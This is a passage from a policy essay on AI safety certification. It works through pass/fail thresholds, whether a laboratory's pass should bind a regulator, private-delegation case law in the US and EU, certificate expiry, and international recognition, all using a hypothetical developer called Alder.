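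The rule also has to allow for chance. If a model would give usable help on 2% of all possible requests of this kind, it would give 3 or more helpful answers on a random sample of 100 about 32% of the time, and so exceed a limit of 2 and fail. It would give 9 or more only about once in 5,000 tests. A result of 3 is a good reason to test again with more requests before imposing a long stop. After a result of 9, Alder can hardly attribute the failure to chance, though it can still dispute how the laboratory scored the answers.

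To do that, the regulator needs the written reasons and the answers themselves, and a confidentiality agreement between Alder and the laboratory must not prevent it from getting them. The public version can leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. The reasons should state whether the laboratory found a danger or merely lacked evidence. In Saparning's scheme, missing evidence leads to either a denial or a human review, depending on the policy. Under Anthropic's framework, giving the evaluator too little time or access is itself a violation, so a developer couldn't avoid a fail by obstructing the test.

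Alder should be able to request a retest after it repairs the model or identifies a specific error in the first test. Repeated attempts make it easier for an unsafe model to pass, so the regulator should see every result and the retest should include new questions.

Evaluators need a deadline, since without one they could hold up a release for as long as they were busy. They also need enough time to do the work, and NTIA cites a proposal for a minimum duration for evaluations before release. A law could set both limits and count the time only from when the evaluator has the access it needs. If the time ran from the date of Alder's application, Alder could use it up by answering questions slowly.

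Finally, a model may fail after people have come to rely on it, perhaps because a new tool has made it more dangerous. An immediate shutdown could disrupt hospitals or other important services. The regulator could first order Alder to disable the dangerous function or stop accepting new customers, and shut the model down only if those measures were inadequate. But the regulator shouldn't exempt a model just because it was released before the test existed, since that would give developers a reason to release models before tests improve.

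## Should a passed evaluation tie the regulator's hands?

If a pass were conclusive and Alder's model gave 1 helpful answer where the limit is 2, the regulator could not halt the release over biological misuse, whatever its own scientists thought. Few proposals go this far, but several arguments for certification, if they are right, also support binding the regulator to a pass.

### The case for certainty

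Alder has to book computing power and sign up customers months before a release. If the regulator can refuse a model that has passed, Alder and its lenders must allow for a refusal they can't predict. The law firm Pillsbury expected the early draft of SB 813 to reduce regulatory uncertainty, and advised companies to build certification into their insurance and risk management. That draft offered protection only in court. A halt could cost Alder more than most lawsuits, so a pass that bound the regulator might be worth more to it than protection in court.

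Hadfield and Clark's case for licensed private regulators starts from governments' lack of technical knowledge. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. He wants outside specialists to take charge of technical decisions, because standards written into a statute today would soon be wrong or irrelevant. But he also supports the bill's emergency power to suspend a model, and he wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's ability to measure models. Repeating every test would require the same scarce specialists the evaluator needs, but a regulator can skip this work and still keep the right to do it.

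A binding pass would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) agrees with Justice Neil Gorsuch that broad emergency and national security powers invite abuse, though he rejects Gorsuch's solution. The usual remedy would be an independent regulator, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, as Ilya Somin (2026) reported in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*. So a president could probably dismiss an AI regulator who refused to delay a disfavoured company's model.

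Even so, a binding pass might only shift political pressure onto the laboratories that evaluate models. An administration that couldn't refuse Alder's model could threaten the licence of the laboratory that passed it. It could also press the laboratory to pass a favoured company's model, and that pass would bind a later regulator.

The last argument for binding the regulator is that it encourages developers to volunteer for evaluation. A developer that volunteers risks a fail that claimants and journalists can use against it, so it wants something in return, as Fathom and TechNet both argued over SB 813. A pass that the regulator may ignore is a weak reward. But this argument hardly applies to compulsory evaluations, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, because developers have to take part anyway.

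### What the regulator may know that the evaluator doesn't

The regulator answers to the public through elected politicians, but a testing laboratory doesn't. Supporters of a binding pass can reply that formal accountability doesn't guarantee good decisions, because officials may abuse their discretion or never use it. If officials would approve every certified model anyway, a binding pass changes little. But a new official or a public scandal can lead the regulator to start using its discretion, whereas restoring that discretion after the legislature has removed it takes a new law.

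A regulator may also have information that no single laboratory has. Suppose Birch, Alder's rival, reports that attackers have defeated its filters with a method that would probably work on Alder's model too. The regulator receives the report, but Alder's laboratory doesn't, because Birch's security problems are confidential. Intelligence agencies might have a similar warning that is classified. The government could brief the laboratory before the test if someone there has a security clearance, but that wouldn't help if the warning arrived a month after Alder's model passed.

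The most serious objection to binding the regulator is that new evidence may emerge after a system passes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks, partly through incident reports. Treating a pass as conclusive would commit the regulator at release, before most of the evidence from actual use exists.

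A pass on the listed risks also gives the regulator no information about other risks. CDT notes that people's uses and misuses of AI systems are hard to foresee, and that experts agree little on the key risks or how they might arise. Supporters can limit the pass to what the laboratory tested, but the boundary may be hard to draw. Suppose Alder's pass covers biological misuse but not cyberattacks. If its model breaks into a research institute's network and copies instructions for growing a virus, Alder will call the incident biological misuse and the regulator will call it a cyberattack.

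### May a private body have the last word in America?

American courts limit how much government power a private body can hold. The limit applies to a binding pass from a private testing laboratory as well as to a veto, since either one lets the laboratory make the final decision on whether the state restrains a release.

In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for every other mine. The Court objected that those producers could use the power against competitors. Four years later, it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

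Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads (2015) concerned performance standards that Amtrak, the passenger railway, wrote jointly with a federal agency. The standards affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak used. A lower court had treated Amtrak as a private company and struck down the law authorizing the standards. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, so it didn't have to decide how much power a private company could have. Justice Samuel Alito, writing separately, objected to a clause under which an arbitrator, possibly a private one, would settle the standards if Amtrak and the agency disagreed. A law that let a private evaluator settle disagreements between an AI developer and the regulator would invite the same objection.

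In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private corporation to help the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy programme. The corporation had to follow the commission's rules, anyone with a complaint could ask the commission to decide the matter afresh, and the commission made the final decisions.

Under the working test from these cases, a private body may assist a public agency if the agency truly supervises it. Courts still disagree about how close the supervision must be, currently in a dispute over horse racing. A 2020 law lets a private authority propose and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to rewrite them.

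That satisfied the Fifth Circuit about the rules but not about their enforcement. In 2024 it objected that the authority could enforce federal law "without the FTC's say-so". The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* quotes those words but reaches the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and they disagreed again. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held it unconstitutional because the authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, and suspend and fine people, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The government and the authority asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision, and both petitions were pending at the end of the month.

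In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) illustrate their view of the test with a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. On their account, the authority watches a video of the race and decides whether the jockey broke the rule. The FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority has in effect made only a recommendation. The brief argues one side of the case, but the example is useful for AI. Alder's laboratory has assisted the regulator if the regulator can read all 100 of the model's answers and make its own count, but the laboratory has made the decision itself if the law forbids a recount.

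The legality of a conclusive pass or fail would be in serious doubt even under the Sixth Circuit's more lenient approach, because the agency must keep "ultimate authority" over how it carries out the law. A fail that took effect at once but that the regulator could review afresh would have a good chance of being upheld in the Sixth Circuit and a worse chance in the Fifth.

Congress could try to avoid the problem by setting the limit of 2 itself and withdrawing the regulator's power over any model that a laboratory finds is below it. The laboratory would then only measure a fact on which the law depends. In Currin v. Wallace (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that imposed tobacco inspections on a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. The comparison works fairly well if the laboratory counts helpful answers, but poorly if it judges whether a model's benefits outweigh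 its catastrophic risk. None of the cases above involved a private body that could shield a company from the state, so a court would have to reason by analogy.

The Appointments Clause could be a further obstacle. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the directors of a private body with binding federal power are federal officers, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the horseracing authority because the authority is private. If the Supreme Court accepted it, the government would have to appoint the people who run any laboratory whose passing evaluations bind the government, which would be close to running the laboratory itself.

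### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

EU law has a similar limit. In the 1950s, the High Authority, a forerunner of today's Commission, let private bodies run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it had to pay. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could review their use against objective criteria. Wide discretion had to stay with the High Authority, because delegating it would shift responsibility for policy to people the treaty had not chosen.

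The Court relaxed the Meroni doctrine in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall, when markets were under threat. Although such a ban involves considerable judgement, the Court upheld the power because the legislation set detailed conditions, the agency had to consult other bodies, and courts could review its decisions. But the agency is a public EU body, and the Court might well be less generous to a private laboratory. In 2024 the Court held that an EU agency's plan to rescue or wind up a failing bank is binding only once the Commission endorses it, which indicates that Meroni still matters.

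If an EU law made a laboratory's count of helpful answers conclusive, the law's defenders could argue that counting is a technical task with objective criteria. They would have a much weaker case if the law let the laboratory decide whether a systemic risk was acceptable. In both Europe and America, therefore, the more judgement an evaluation requires, the more important it is that a public body can overrule the result.

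### Rules between advice and a guarantee

A legislature can give developers some of the certainty of a binding pass without giving up the power to stop a dangerous model.

| Rule after a pass | Predictability for the developer | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can override the pass, but only with published evidence and reasons | High if the burden of proof is heavy, moderate if it is light | Good only if the burden is light enough for the regulator to act in time |
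| The pass binds until it expires or the model changes substantially | High, but for a limited period | Poor against dangers that appear before the pass ends |
| No penalties for releasing the model, but the regulator may still stop it | Moderate, since Alder can lose sales but won't be fined | Good, since the regulator keeps its power over the model |
| A faster decision | Moderate on timing, low on the outcome | Good if the regulator has time to read the evidence |

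To see how much the regulator should have to prove, suppose, as before, that releasing an unsafe model costs ten times as much as withholding a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, stopping it is the right choice when

10 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11,

which is about 9%. If the law required proof that the model was more likely unsafe than safe, the regulator could not act until p exceeded 50%. It would have to allow a model with a 40% chance of being unsafe, although the expected loss from releasing it would be almost seven times the expected benefit. For serious dangers, it makes more sense to ask the regulator for substantial grounds for doubt than for proof that the model is unsafe.

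The right expiry date depends on how fast the evidence goes out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a new tool or method of attack would turn Alder's pass into a fail. The chance of this happening within n months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three months, 26% for six and 46% for a year. The EU AI Act lets notified bodies issue certificates for up to four years for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses it lists. At the same invented rate, a four-year pass for a frontier model would have a 91% chance of being out of date by the end.

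The pass also needs a definition of substantial change, or Alder will have to guess which updates end it. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial change. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. Alder could similarly list the updates it expected to make, and the laboratory could test them in advance. A substantial change that wasn't on the list, such as weakening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, would end the pass.

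The regulator could reopen a pass before it expires if new evidence appeared or someone found an error in the test. The law could forbid the regulator to reopen a pass merely because new officials took a different view of the same evidence. That would address much of the worry about political interference, but it would also leave a bad judgement in place until the pass expired, which is another reason to keep the period short.

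Protecting a developer from penalties makes sense if it acted honestly. If Alder gave the laboratory full access and sold the version the laboratory tested, a fine for a danger that nobody had noticed would do little to make Alder more careful. But the protection should not cover a danger that Alder knew about and the laboratory missed, because that would give Alder a reason to keep quiet during the test. The protection should also end when the regulator orders a halt, so that Alder can't go on selling the model without risking a fine.

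A faster track would give Alder a decision in, say, 10 days while other developers wait 60. This would reward testing without promising an approval, and leave the regulator more time for models with no outside evidence. But 10 days is too short to rerun a difficult test, so the regulator would need the laboratory's full results at the start and the right to extend the deadline if those results look doubtful.

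These rules can be combined. Alder could have a presumption in its favour for six months and protection from penalties, while the regulator could still act on new evidence. Alder's lenders would still face some risk of a halt, but they would know what could cause one. This combination would address most of the concerns behind a binding pass. The exception is the fear of a regulator determined to block a company for political reasons, but a court that can quickly review the reasons for a halt would protect against that better than a binding pass would.

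### When should one country accept another's certificate?

Alder will probably want to sell its model in many countries. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its release. If each government ran its own tests, Alder would face repeated delays, and the few competent evaluators would spend their time on duplicate work. Small countries might have no evaluators.

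A government can accept a foreign measurement and still make its own decision, as American agencies can with FedRAMP assessments. Britain and the United States began sharing measurements in 2024, when their AI institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither government agreed to be bound by the other's view of what was safe.

Accepting a foreign regulator's decision itself makes sense only if its limit is at least as strict as the local one and its test covers the risks that matter locally. A filter that blocks dangerous requests in English may miss them in Swahili. The importing government also needs the full report, prompt notice if the other country withdraws the certificate, and some assurance that the foreign regulator isn't going easy on a national champion.

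Recognition could also let developers shop among governments. Suppose five countries accept each other's passes, each country's test wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models, and the errors are independent. If a developer can apply to all five and needs only one pass, an unsafe model has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of entering all five markets. If each country relied only on its own test, each market would admit 20% of unsafe models. The countries could reduce this risk by sharing every refusal and treating a fail in one country as a reason to suspend recognition in the others until the disagreement is resolved.

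The importing country should keep the power to stop a certified model, just as ports can detain ships that hold valid certificates. It also needs enough expertise to use that power. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's aviation regulator relied heavily on the FAA's assessment of the aircraft. Afterwards it carried out its own review and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. A country without the expertise to do its own review would have had to choose which foreign regulator to trust.
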